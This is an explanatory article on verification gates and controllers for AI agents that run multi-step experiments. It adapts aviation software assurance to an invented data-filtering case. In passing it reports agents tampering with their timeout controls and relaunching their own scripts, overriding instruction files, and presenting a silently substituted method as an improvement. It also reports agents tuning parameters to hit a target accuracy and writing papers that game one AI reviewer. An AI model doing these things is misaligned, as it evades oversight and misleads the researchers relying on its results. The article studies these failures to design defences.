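# Verification gates for AI agents that run multi-step experiments

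## Agents that run experiments and the idea of a verification gate

An AI agent is a large language model running in a control loop. The model picks an action, an ordinary program carries it out with a tool (such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a pipetting robot), and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Research groups now use agents to run whole experiments, with people supplying little more than the question. Each step of such an experiment produces something the next step depends on, such as a plan, a script or a table of scores. An early mistake may not crash anything, so it can carry through the later steps and lead to a well-written but false conclusion.

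A verification gate is a checkpoint between two steps where work continues only if the output of the first step meets a requirement set before that step began. Engineers of aircraft software and other safety-critical systems have worked in roughly this way for decades. Trying the same practice on agents is natural, but it is less clear how much of it will still work, because agents break several of the assumptions behind it.

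### From question to claim

The agent turns a question into an experimental design, writes and runs code for it, collects the evidence and states a claim. Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this sequence the Scientific Assurance Chain in *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*. The sequence usually loops, since the evidence from one round shapes the design of the next. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, one of the starting points for *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), is about as simple as such a loop gets. A single agent reads the state of a code repository, changes the architecture or the training settings in one Python script, runs a trial, evaluates it and repeats.

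*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system from Google. Given a problem from a published machine-learning paper, the system looks for weaknesses in the existing method, generates ideas, tests them on a slice of the benchmark and then on all of it, removes components one at a time to see which matter, and writes a paper. At most stages a second agent, the critic, accepts the output, sends it back for refinement or discards it. One problem takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765. The system reportedly beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. The evidence for the quality of its papers comes mostly from AI reviewers, although nine human reviewers read 33 of them and rated them about equal to accepted human work.

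AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs the same kind of loop on physical instruments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, divide the work among six agents. One plans the procedure with help from others that search the literature, propose improvements and track reagents. Another writes the instrument code, and the last runs it, checks the result and reports back to the planner. *Nature* published a later version on 4 November 2026. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, relays the team's account that the system wrote data into DNA and read it back without error over 11,382 instrument operations, while people still refilled the reagents and maintained the machines.

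The people who build these systems are fairly open about how they fail. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. Yamada, Lange and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in the experiments and inaccurate citations among its common faults. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to produce a paper autonomously, three of which failed. In one of them, the plan called for a particular combination of a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will respond) and a tree-search planner. Training hit its time limits after 1% of the steps, and the agent then rewrote the script around a simpler method and presented the change as an improvement. Twist and colleagues would class a substitution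 like that as a silent failure, because the program can run to completion while the procedure is wrong.

Those four attempts ran on models from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Silent failures are still there. When Nam and colleagues switched off the agents that repair ScientistTwo's papers, an audit could reproduce the reported scores of all 50 papers, and yet 11 of the 50 described a method that did not match the code. Anyone who re-ran the code and compared the numbers would have found nothing wrong. (With the repair agents on, the audit found no mismatch in 49 papers, but those agents look for the same faults that the audit looks for, so the clean result is weaker evidence than it seems.)

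### One experiment and its vocabulary

The terms are easiest to pin down on a small invented case. A team asks an agent whether a data-filtering method raises a small language model's benchmark score above a baseline of 70.0%, which is what the model scores after training on the unfiltered data. The filter uses a hosted language model to rate every training document for quality and throws out the ones with low ratings. The agent has to build the filter, train the small model on what remains and say whether the score went up. The work has six steps, and each ends in an *artifact*, meaning something that a person or a program can inspect:

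1. The plan names the filter, the training data, the benchmark and the comparison that will settle the question.
2. The code implements the filter, the training and the scoring.
3. The filtered dataset contains the documents that the filter kept.
4. The run record holds the trained model, the logs and the model's answer to every benchmark question.
5. The score file turns those answers into a percentage.
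6. The claim states whether the filter beat 70.0%.

*Verification* checks that an artifact meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification is right for the purpose. Suppose the plan requires that the filtered dataset contain none of the benchmark's questions, since a model that has seen them in training will score well for the wrong reason. Searching the dataset for the text of those questions is verification. Validation includes asking whether a text search is good enough, since it would miss a paraphrased question, and whether the benchmark measures an ability the team cares about.

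A *verification objective* states what someone must show about the artifact and what evidence they must use. For the dataset, the objective might be that no benchmark question appears in the filtered data, as shown by the output of a search over the whole file. The team fixes the objective before the step runs, mainly because people and agents can very easily find reasons to dismiss a failed check once they have seen a score of 71.0%.

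A *gate* is a binding decision point that the work passes only if the artifact meets its objective. Many checks in current systems are not binding. ScientistTwo uses a gate when it drops an idea that has not satisfied the critic within a fixed number of attempts. Its simulated peer review has a target score of 8 out of 10, but a paper still below 8 when the review budget runs out moves on anyway, so the review is closer to advice. A gate can err by letting a faulty artifact through (a *false pass*) or by stopping a sound one (a *false block*).

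Some verdicts come from a *deterministic check*, ordinary program logic that always returns the same verdict on the same artifact. The search for benchmark questions is a deterministic check. Other verdicts have to come from a *judge*, a language model that assesses an artifact. The team would probably need a judge to decide whether the code implements the filter described in the plan, because no simple program can compare a paragraph of prose with a script.

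Judges are flexible, but a system that writes papers can learn to satisfy a particular judge. ScientistTwo revises its papers using feedback from an AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, and Nam and colleagues also scored the papers with a reviewer that the system never saw during development. On 49 problems, the first round of revision improved results with both reviewers. The second round raised the number of papers ScholarPeer would accept from 39 to 46, while the unseen reviewer's count fell from 36 to 34. The drop of two may well be noise, but the unseen reviewer's count showed no gain to match ScholarPeer's seven extra acceptances.

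The *controller* is the ordinary program that runs the checks and enforces their verdicts, and the agent cannot override it. In the filtering experiment, it could be a script on a separate machine that alone can start a training job, and does so only after the dataset has passed. The controller is kept separate because agents may change controls they can access. Twist and colleagues cite reports of The AI Scientist's agents relaunching their own scripts and modifying the timeout controls.

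An *oracle* is whatever supplies the correct answer to compare an output with, or a reliable verdict on that output. AutoDNA's storage experiment had an excellent oracle because the team knew which data went in. The filtering experiment has oracles for some of its steps. An exact search shows whether a given string occurs in a file, and recomputing the percentage from the saved answers shows whether the arithmetic is right. But there is no oracle for whether the filter helps, since that is what the experiment is meant to find out. Twist and colleagues treat this as a fundamental problem for testing scientific software the way engineers test other software.

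### Outputs that vary and steps that cannot run again

The filtering experiment has two sources of randomness. The first is the language model, which normally samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different plan or script each time. The second is the training of the small model. If the agent trains it three times on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the documents, the scores might be 69.6%, 70.3% and 71.0%. This spread is the *seed noise*, and it makes a single run at 71.0% weak evidence that the filter beat 70.0%.

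Variation in the agent's decisions is harder to handle than variation in the score. Trehan and Chopra found that their coding agent often set its own hyperparameters, such as learning rates and batch sizes, instead of consulting the plan, until the person supervising could no longer tell what the experimental conditions were. Two runs of the same experiment can therefore have different conditions. Software tests often compare a program's output with a stored correct output, but a gate that applied this check to an agent's scripts would block nearly everything, including sound work.

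The obvious remedy for noise is to run the step again, but often that is not possible. *Re-execution* means running a step again from the same inputs, with the model and tools producing new outputs, so it can show whether a result would happen again. *Replay* means reconstructing a past run from its recorded model and tool outputs, so it can show only what happened in that run.

The most obvious obstacle to re-execution is cost. At ScientistTwo's average price, five complete runs of one problem would cost almost $19,000, and running them one after another would take most of two weeks. The model may also have changed in the meantime, since companies update and withdraw the models they host. When Nam and colleagues replaced ScientistTwo's coding agent and the model behind it with another pair on five problems, the number of successes fell from four to three, and the average gain on the successful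 ones rose from 3.8% to 16.7%. Five problems are too few to rank the two set-ups, but a run with a replacement model is clearly a new experiment. If the vendor retires the model that rated the invented team's documents, nobody can regenerate the filtered dataset from its inputs, no matter how carefully the agent kept its code.

Laboratory experiments use up their materials, so a second attempt uses a different sample on a different day. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the reasons that what happens at the bench differs from the biological protocol. Some of these faults are easy to catch beforehand. For example, AutoDNA's programming agent detected that its own code lacked a step for transferring reagent, without which the instruments would have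 heated and measured empty wells. Others are discovered late. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab at Berkeley had autonomously synthesized dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers raised questions about it.

Even a purely computational step can give a different result when repeated if it depends on outside information that has changed. The AI Scientist searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing papers. An idea that passes this search might fail it a few months later because somebody else has published it.

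### What published systems leave for a checker

When an experiment cannot be rerun, a checker has only the records of the original run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how many systems publish such records. The searches covered work from 2023 to June 2026, with a few older systems added by hand for contrast. After duplicates were removed, 125 candidates remained, and screening cut these to 35. One coder then read 26 of the 35 in full, 24 of which were runnable systems, and recorded seven things about each, including its level of autonomy, the artifacts it released and whether it disclosed how it selected its results.

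Of the 24 runnable systems, 20 (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Prompts are available for 71%, and 67% disclose how they chose the result they reported, which matters when an agent has made many attempts and written up one. For the filtering experiment, a team at the common level of disclosure would publish the filter and the training script, but an outsider who read both could not tell which of several runs produced the 71.0% result.

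The survey also covered whether an oracle outside the system ever steers the loop. Nine of the 24 systems feed their results back into the next round. Seven of these use an internal signal, such as a metric or an automated reviewer's score, and the released material for an eighth does not show how the feedback works. The ninth, a materials-science platform called CAMEO, uses physical measurements to select the next experiment, but it predates language-model agents. Some agents' hypotheses are still checked in the laboratory. A table in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists human laboratory experiments as the check for two biomedical systems, whereas for ScientistTwo it lists AI reviewers and human scoring of a subset.

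Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. A second coder blindly labeled ten of the systems on the four most subjective dimensions and agreed with the first coder on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, 60% for novelty checks, 60% for result selection and 50% for autonomy. The second coder read only abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or traces, so the exercise tested whether the labels are repeatable but not whether the full-text reading was correct. Ding and colleagues therefore call the interpretive rates directional. The 83% and 38% figures rely on the released-artifact labels, which had the highest agreement. The finding about oracles deserves more caution because it relies on the autonomy labels, on which the coders agreed half the time. The survey also did not test whether any of the released code runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems whose published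 code works.

### The model from safety-critical software

Software that flies an aircraft has to be right before passengers board, but testing cannot cover every situation that will arise in flight. The aviation industry therefore sets objectives in advance and requires evidence for each one. An objective might be that every requirement has a test, or that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. The evidence has to be something an inspector can open, such as a test result or the record of a review, rather than a general impression that the developers are competent.

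All this is expensive, so the rigor scales with the harm a failure could do. Rushby (2017) reports that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, where the consequences are minor. Of these, 33 at Level A and five at Level D also require *independence*, meaning that someone other than the author performs the check. This keeps the outcome from depending on the author's blind spots and incentives.

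The scheme works because of three usually unstated properties of conventional software. The program that flies is the same one that passed the tests. Its behavior is repeatable, so a test it passed once will pass again if nobody has changed the code. Its requirements are also known beforehand, and without them nobody could write objectives. Machine learning had strained these assumptions before agents came along. The *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, acknowledges that existing practice does not consider assurance requirements for the parts of a system that learn from data.

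Agents are even harder to verify. The agent in the filtering experiment writes a new program each time it runs and may revise it halfway through, so there is no finished program to certify once. Its behavior is also only roughly repeatable. Twist and colleagues make the same criticism of software-engineering methods in general, which tend to assume that requirements and implementations are fairly stable.

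The assumption about requirements holds up better than the other two. Before any training starts, the team can specify that the benchmark questions must be absent from the data, that the scoring must use all of the questions, and that the number in the claim must match the number in the score file, even though it cannot specify the correct score.

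## Setting a verification objective for each step

DO-178C lists objectives and rarely prescribes how to meet them, but a company must show evidence that it has met them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) reports on a flight-control team that moved from yearly releases to short development cycles and still met every objective at the strictest level. Agents need similar freedom because nobody can prescribe their route from question to claim, but a team can decide in advance what an agent has to show along the way.

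### How DO-178C sets its objectives

An annex to the standard groups the objectives by process in ten tables, covering processes such as planning, development, verification and configuration management (keeping track of versions). Each row contains an objective, for example that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. It also lists the software levels at which the objective applies, whether someone independent has to check it at each level, and which document will hold the evidence.

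The level depends on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

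These are Umer's counts, and they match Rushby's for Levels A and D. Most of the drop in objectives is between Levels C and D. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, though Level A also requires more independent checks and more thorough testing. Level E software has no objectives to meet, but the developer still has to show the regulator why the software counts as harmless.

DO-178C also requires each project to define *transition criteria*, the conditions for starting a process or returning to it. For example, a project might forbid writing code from a requirement until that requirement has passed a review, has a version number and traces to a requirement of the whole aircraft system. Not all the inputs have to be complete, so coding can start on one function while analysts are still writing the requirements for another. Umer describes a process by Marsden and colleagues that went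 further, running the whole life cycle separately for each function and holding a small internal review at every transition. A gate in an agent's workflow is similar, but a program enforces it and the transitions may be minutes apart.

*Traceability* links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links have to work in both directions, so that an engineer can start from a requirement, such as holding a set altitude, and see whether it was implemented and tested, or start from a piece of code and see whether any requirement calls for it.

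For agents, the backward direction may well be more useful. When Trehan and Chopra's coding agent chose its own learning rates, it created settings in the code that had no counterpart in the plan, and a backward trace finds such settings. DO-178C allows additions like these, which it calls *derived requirements*, but developers have to record them, justify them and pass them to the people who assess safety. No plan fixes every setting, so the gate could likewise accept the agent's own choices as long as they appear on a list that somebody reviews before the run.

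### Six stages and a failure at each

The Scientific Assurance Chain of Twist and colleagues divides an experiment into intent, experimental design, implementation, execution, evidence and claim. Each transition between stages must preserve whatever later work depends on, such as the question, its assumptions, the limits on method and the origin of the data. For example, if the question calls for a control, the design must include it. Checking the design on its own could miss that the control was left out, because a design without it may be good for a different question.

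The filtering experiment fits this chain if the written question is treated as a separate artifact that comes before the plan, and the filtered dataset and run record are both counted as part of execution. Twist and colleagues illustrate the chain with one documented failure per stage. They picked these cases to cover every stage, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is.

**Intent.** Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, produced some plausible ones that did not address its users' question. The agent in the filtering experiment could drift in the same way, from testing whether this filter raises the score to searching for the filter that raises it most. The team would then not have its answer, even if every later step were correct.

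**Experimental design.** *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 published claims that agents try to reproduce. One claim is that a neural network predicts which phases an alloy will contain with an accuracy of about 0.89 on test samples with a temperature between 1,250 and 1,450. The data file stores temperature in its last column, rescaled so that the correct samples have values from about 0.384 to 0.576. Without working this out, the agent searched the 35 columns for one that looked like a temperature and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the combination that came closest to the published accuracy, with a result of 0.8894.

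Any check on the final number would have passed this run. AutoMat's own evaluator, which is also an agent, noticed the problem and gave the run 2 out of 5 for scientific rigor, but its overall grade was 4, which AutoMat counts as a successful reproduction. An acceptance rule that blends several scores into one can therefore let through an artifact that fails on the most important property, so it is safer for a gate to require each property separately. The evaluator found circular reasoning, which includes tuning parameters to hit the target, in 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the agent being evaluated, although its labels for types of failure agreed only moderately with those of human experts.

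**Implementation.** *EXP-Bench* (2025) contains 461 tasks from 51 AI papers, each requiring an agent to carry out an experiment that researchers have already done. Twist and colleagues cite it for reconstructed experiments that kept the broad goal but contained invalid operations. After their coding agent replaced planned methods with simpler ones, Trehan and Chopra separated writing code from running it, with a check in between. But they put this rule in the agent's instruction files, and the agent sometimes overrode instructions in those files.

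**Execution.** The code and limits used during the run must be the ones the team approved, and the agent should not be able to edit either. In The AI Scientist, for example, agents used excessive storage and tampered with their timeouts.

Dilan-Pantojas and colleagues found substantial errors when AI systems read numbers off figures in scientific papers. Once a misread number is in a table, the software that processes the table can't distinguish it from a correct one. The filtering experiment has a similar risk if the scoring script misreads some of the model's answers.

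In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents whether the arrival times of photons at a detector can distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. The agents investigated with a physics simulation. Five agents received no hints, and three of them computed the share of an event's photons that arrive in the first fifth or quarter of the event's duration. At 10 meters, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates the two well. The agents said this was because light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst.

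Their data contradicted this explanation. In the first nanosecond, muon events received 37% of their photons and electron events only 17%, so muons had the sharper burst. The separation came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had about eight times as many as a muon event, so a few late arrivals stretched its duration and almost all its other photons fell into the early part. At 25 meters, where the counts are nearly equal, the separation disappeared. Eulig, who did all the classifying alone, classified seven of 28 runs as correct results with a wrong explanation.

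### Objectives for the filtering experiment

A plan can describe what each step should do without specifying how to verify the result. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from the *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the output. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0", the two coincide because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For most steps of an experiment, they differ. For example, "keep the high-quality documents" describes the task but gives a checker nothing to compare the output against. The step needs a testable criterion, such as "keep exactly those documents with a stored rating of 4 or 5".

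The following table gives an objective of this kind for each step. The *hash* in the fifth row is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage and artifact | Property to show | Evidence | Acceptance rule | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: written question | It names the filter, the model, the benchmark, the 70.0% baseline and the decision that depends on the answer | The text, marked up by a team member | Every item present | The team rewrites it; the agent does not start |
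| Design: plan | It keeps every condition in the question and fixes the rating prompt, the cut-off, the number of training runs and the rule for comparing scores | A list linking each condition to a line of the plan | No condition without a line; no empty field | Back to the agent before it writes code |
| Implementation: code | It carries out the planned filter, training and scoring, and any extra settings are on the list of derived requirements | Comparison of settings with the plan; a test on 100 documents with known ratings; a judge's reading of plan and code | All settings accounted for; all 100 documents handled correctly; no mismatch found | Back to the agent with the failing case |
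| Execution: filtered dataset | It contains no benchmark question and exactly the documents that the plan says to keep | A search of the whole file; a fresh selection from the stored ratings | No matches; identical lists | No training; repair the filter and keep the rejected file |
| Execution: run record | The approved code ran to the end on the approved data | Hashes and step counts recorded by the controller | Hashes match; no missing steps; one answer for every question | Mark the run invalid, keep its record, run again |
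| Evidence: score file | The percentage follows from the saved answers | A separate program's recomputation | Exact match | Find the scoring error before using the score |
| Claim: conclusion | Its number and scope match the evidence, and no result in the record contradicts its explanation | Comparison with the score file; a judge's reading of the claim against all results | Same number; a person has resolved every contradiction | Narrow or withdraw the claim |

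The run record stays on file even when a run fails, because forward traceability requires every training run to lead either to a reported result or to a stated reason for excluding it. Under this rule, the agent cannot train ten models and report the best without disclosing the other nine.

An objective can look specific and still be too loose. In another part of Eulig's experiment, agents had to follow five steps, one of which was to ask what could be wrong with their conclusions. All five agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 computed the quantity that separates the particles properly, which is the share of photons in a short window at the start. But four of them tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, and the signal is strongest between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds, so they saw a weak effect and moved on to something else. All five would have met the objective "compute the early share of photons."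 The objective also needed to specify the window length, which is hard to do without already knowing a fair amount about the physics.

### The Verification Contract

An objective has to settle more than fits in a table cell. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a fuller document called a *Verification Contract*, designed for software written by coding agents. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims specific enough to turn out false, and the evidence each guarantee needs. An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before implementation starts, so that the builder cannot adjust the claims to fit what it built. After the checks, an *assurance report* marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and lists what the checks did not cover.

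For the filtered dataset, the two documents might look like this:

```
VERIFICATION CONTRACT: filtered dataset

The objective for this step is that the filtered data contain none of the benchmark's questions (D1). This means that no question occurs word for word in any document (G1.1), and that changes in case, spacing or punctuation do not hide a match (G1.2). The evidence is a search of the whole file for all 1,000 questions, after normalizing the text, with 0 matches. Whether a paraphrased question counts is still an open question.

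The objective for the filtering step is to verify that the filter kept the documents that the plan says to keep (D2). This requires that every original document has exactly one stored rating (G2.1) and that the filtered data contain all documents rated 4 or 5 and no others (G2.2). The evidence is that a new selection from the stored ratings gives the same list of documents as the filtered data.

ASSURANCE REPORT: filtered dataset

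D1             VERIFIED   0 matches for 1,000 questions
D2             VIOLATED   212 documents without a rating are in the data
NOT VERIFIED   paraphrased questions; whether ratings track quality
RECOMMENDATION BLOCK
```

The code might have kept the 212 documents by default after their rating requests timed out. Nothing would have crashed, and training would have run normally.

The open question is there because the team hasn't decided what counts as contamination. If paraphrases count, the text search is not enough evidence for D1 and someone has to add another check. Sion and April want ambiguities like this written down so that nobody resolves them silently, as an agent could easily do by how it writes the search. The "not verified" line is for someone who reads the final claim months later and needs to know that nobody ruled out paraphrased questions.

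Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. AutoMat's grade of 4 for a run with the wrong data supports their choice.

The format has no track record yet. Sion and April wrote their excerpt as an illustration, and their experiment, which compared a builder's tests with those of a separate verifier, used no contracts. It is also unclear how well the format suits research. Software requirements may stay the same for weeks, but an agent running experiments can revise its design every hour, and if a person must approve each revision, the agent will spend most of its time waiting. A team could reduce the waiting by approving stable requirements, such as those on contamination and complete scoring, once and then reviewing only the parts that change.

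A contract also cannot guarantee that its requirements are the right ones. Sion and April identify two gaps that verification alone cannot close: one between what people want and what the specification says, and one between the assumed environment and the real one. The filtering experiment has both gaps. The benchmark may not measure what the team cares about, and a filter that helps a small model may not help the large one the team eventually wants to train.

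### How much checking each step deserves

Full contracts for seven artifacts would be excessive for an experiment that takes an afternoon. DO-178C avoids this kind of excess with levels based on the severity of a failure. Severity alone does not help much within a single experiment, because an undetected error at almost any step leads to a wrong claim. Steps differ more in whether anyone can redo them and in how many later steps depend on them.

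The grading below, made for the filtering experiment, adds these two factors to DO-178C's idea. No standard prescribes it, nobody has tested it, and its cut-offs are arbitrary.

A step starts with 1 point if its claim will only guide the team's next attempt, 2 if someone will publish the claim or spend serious money because of it, and 3 if an error could injure people. The step gets another point if nobody could redo it or undo its effects later, and another if three or more later steps depend on it.

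Suppose the team will use the result to choose the data for an expensive training run, so every step starts at 2. The filtered dataset gets both extra points, for a total of 4, because the vendor may withdraw the model that rated the documents, and because the run record, score file and claim all depend on the dataset. The question, plan and code each get 3 because they are easy to redo but a lot depends on them. The claim also gets 3, because the team cannot recover money it has already spent because of it. The run record and score file stay at 2 because the team can train again on the saved dataset and can recompute the score in seconds.

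A step with more points should get more checks, and more of them should be independent, just as DO-178C requires independence for a much larger share of objectives at Level A than at Level D. A step with 2 points might get only deterministic checks. At 3 points, a judge or a person who had no part in producing the artifact also reads it. At 4 points, a person has to approve it, and the team archives everything needed to repeat the check, which for the dataset includes every rating.

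Counting the later steps that depend on a given step causes trouble in a loop, because everything in the tenth round depends in some way on the first. The simplest fix is to stop counting at the end of each round and treat whatever carries over as a new input with its own gate.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that someone can write the requirement before the step runs. In aviation, each test comes from a requirement and includes an expected result. Nobody can write down an expected score for the filtering experiment, because its main question has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a result is correct. Several methods partly solve this oracle problem.

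One objective is to check the procedure and ignore the answer, which Twist and colleagues call *method conformance*. In the AutoMat case, a few lines of code could have compared the agent's column and range with the correct ones. That check would have stopped the run whether the accuracy was 0.89 or 0.30.

But a conformance check needs a plan detailed enough to compare against, and agents may not write such plans unprompted. Huang and colleagues gave a model the papers and files but did not let it run anything. An evaluator rated its understanding of the claims at 4.88 out of 5, but its grasp of the necessary parameters at only 3.83. For 28 of the 85 claims, the model understood the claim but could not specify how to reproduce it. Nobody calibrated the evaluator against experts for this test, so the exact scores are less certain than the gap between them. A plan can therefore read well but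 lack the details a conformance check needs. The gate for the plan should check for specific values, which is why every field in the table must be filled in.

Another approach is to check properties that must hold whatever the answer is. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score can be 71.0% but not 71.04%. The numbers of documents the filter kept and discarded must add up to the original total. *Property-based testing* checks such a rule on many generated inputs, so a program could create thousands of small collections with random ratings and run the selection code on each one. These tests take little effort and find many ordinary bugs, but an experiment that is wrong from start to finish can pass all of them.

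*Metamorphic relations* describe how an output must change, if at all, when the input changes, so they can reveal an error even if nobody knows the correct output for either input. For example, raising the cut-off for the ratings must never add a document to the filtered dataset. Scoring the same saved answers in a different order must give the same percentage.

Some relations test the explanation as well as the code. If the filter works because it removes bad documents, then removing the same number at random should help less, and keeping only the worst documents should make the model worse. Each comparison needs at least one more training run and depends on a theory of how the filter works, so a surprising outcome could mean that the theory is wrong and the code is fine. Twist and colleagues mention that finding good relations takes knowledge of the field, and that when one fails it can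 be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the software, the data or the method. The gate can block the claim before the cause is known, but someone has to find the cause afterwards.

Eulig's regime-shift check takes the relation from the agent's own claim. A checker identifies the agent's explanation, derives from it which of two quantities should be larger under conditions the agent did not use as support, and checks this against data from those conditions. One agent called the spread of arrival times a robust way to tell two particles apart, but in its own data the order of the two particles was reversed at 25 meters.

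This check flagged four of the seven runs with wrong explanations. In the other three, the agent misread the early burst, and catching that error required a comparison with a measure already known to be correct, which would not be available for a real discovery. Eulig also designed the checks after classifying the runs, so although they caught all seven, we don't know how many wrong explanations they would catch in new runs. A failed check is strong evidence against an explanation, but a passed check is only weak evidence for it, because a wrong explanation can still predict correctly under every condition tested.

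### What no objective captures

An experiment can meet all of these objectives and still not be worth much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

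The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own GPU environments and needed help with only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software that ran them. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly, and that the conclusions did not follow. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

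This work would have met many of the objectives in the table. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments or data, and the agents supplied a script to reproduce their results. A check on the scope of the claim might have caught the leap that Nguyen objected to, but it would not have improved the experiments.

A working gate would have prevented some of the failures. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which a simple program could have detected. Another gate kept the agents from writing the paper until they had explored for 48 hours, but a second agent could waive it, and one run finished exploring after five hours. The agents also rejected ideas hastily, abandoning their most ambitious ones within ten hours, often after small tests. A gate could require evidence that a test was large enough to detect an effect before the agent gives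 up on an idea.

The agents' behavior during revision is harder to fix. A reviewing agent read each draft and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and rarely rethought the experiments. A gate that compares claims with evidence would reward this behavior, because almost any result supports a claim that is narrow enough. It is unclear whether making the reviewing agent's verdict binding would solve the problem, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether the agent would have accepted a good one.

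Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an agent's work and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Stronger models released since then may choose their experiments better, but that would not make their choices easier to express as an objective.

The filtering experiment could go wrong in the same way. A program can confirm that the 71.0% in the claim matches the score file, but somebody who knows the field has to judge whether the team would learn anything useful from a one-point gain on this benchmark. Asking that person costs least when the plan reaches its gate, before anyone has paid for the training.

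## How a gate reaches and enforces a verdict

A verification objective has no effect until a controller applies it to a particular file and acts on the result. Suppose the controller receives the filtered dataset with the 212 unrated documents still in it. The controller needs rules for which version of the file to check, which checks to run first, where to send the work for repair and when to give up.

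### One gate as an algorithm

The procedure below combines features of several published designs.

```
GATE(artifact, objective)
  1  Copy the artifact to storage that the agent cannot write to.
     Record the hash of the copy.
  2  Run every deterministic check on the copy. Save each output.
       A check cannot run -> STOP: "no verdict", with the error
       A check fails      -> go to 5
  3  If the objective includes a question that no program can answer,
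     give a judge the copy, the specification and the question.
       The judge objects  -> go to 5
  4  Record the verdict, the hash and the evidence.
     ACCEPT: start the next step on the copy.
  5  Record the rejection and identify the level at fault.
       Retries left -> RETURN the work to that level with the evidence
       None left    -> STOP: name the level and the failed check
```

The copy in step 1 ensures that the model is trained on the same file that passed the checks. Without the copy, the agent might change the file while the checks are still running, for example by rerunning the filter to fix a formatting problem. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes production coding agents whose evidence counts only for one version of the work. In one recorded case, the work had changed since its approval, and the workflow stopped instead of reusing the old approval and test results.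 *LoopSkill* (2026) uses a program called the Gateway to reject any request to advance that is out of date, malformed or unauthorized, so an agent can't advance just by writing "passed" into a status file.

In step 2, the dataset passes the search for benchmark questions but fails the comparison with the stored ratings. Deterministic checks run before the judge because they take almost no compute, and there is no point in having a model read a file that a program has already rejected. If the dataset had passed, a judge could have looked for paraphrased benchmark questions. A program would pick out the documents closest in wording to each question, and the judge would read only those.

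A language-model judge should not be able to overrule a failed programmatic check. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) follow this rule in AgentGuardUtil, a verifier for in-car voice assistants described in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*. The verifier's language-model critic can dismiss findings that the programmatic checks marked as uncertain, but it cannot dismiss definite findings or add new ones.

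Step 5 is hard because a fault often shows up at a later stage than the one that caused it. If the code keeps every document whose rating request timed out, running the same filter again may well produce the same kind of faulty dataset, so the work has to go back to the code. If the plan never said what to do with unrated documents, the work has to go back to the plan, and everything built on the old plan needs checking again. After perhaps three rejections, the controller stops and reports which check failed and at which level. The limit on rejections should be low because each retry gives faulty work another chance to pass by mistake.

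A check can also crash, which leaves the controller with no information about the artifact. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore gives a gate three possible answers, including "I cannot tell". AgentGuardUtil instead ignores a check that crashes, so that a broken check cannot block a good reply. It also sends its final revision without checking it again. This may be reasonable when a driver is waiting for an answer, but an experiment can usually wait an hour for someone to repair a check, and training on a contaminated dataset wastes far more time than that.

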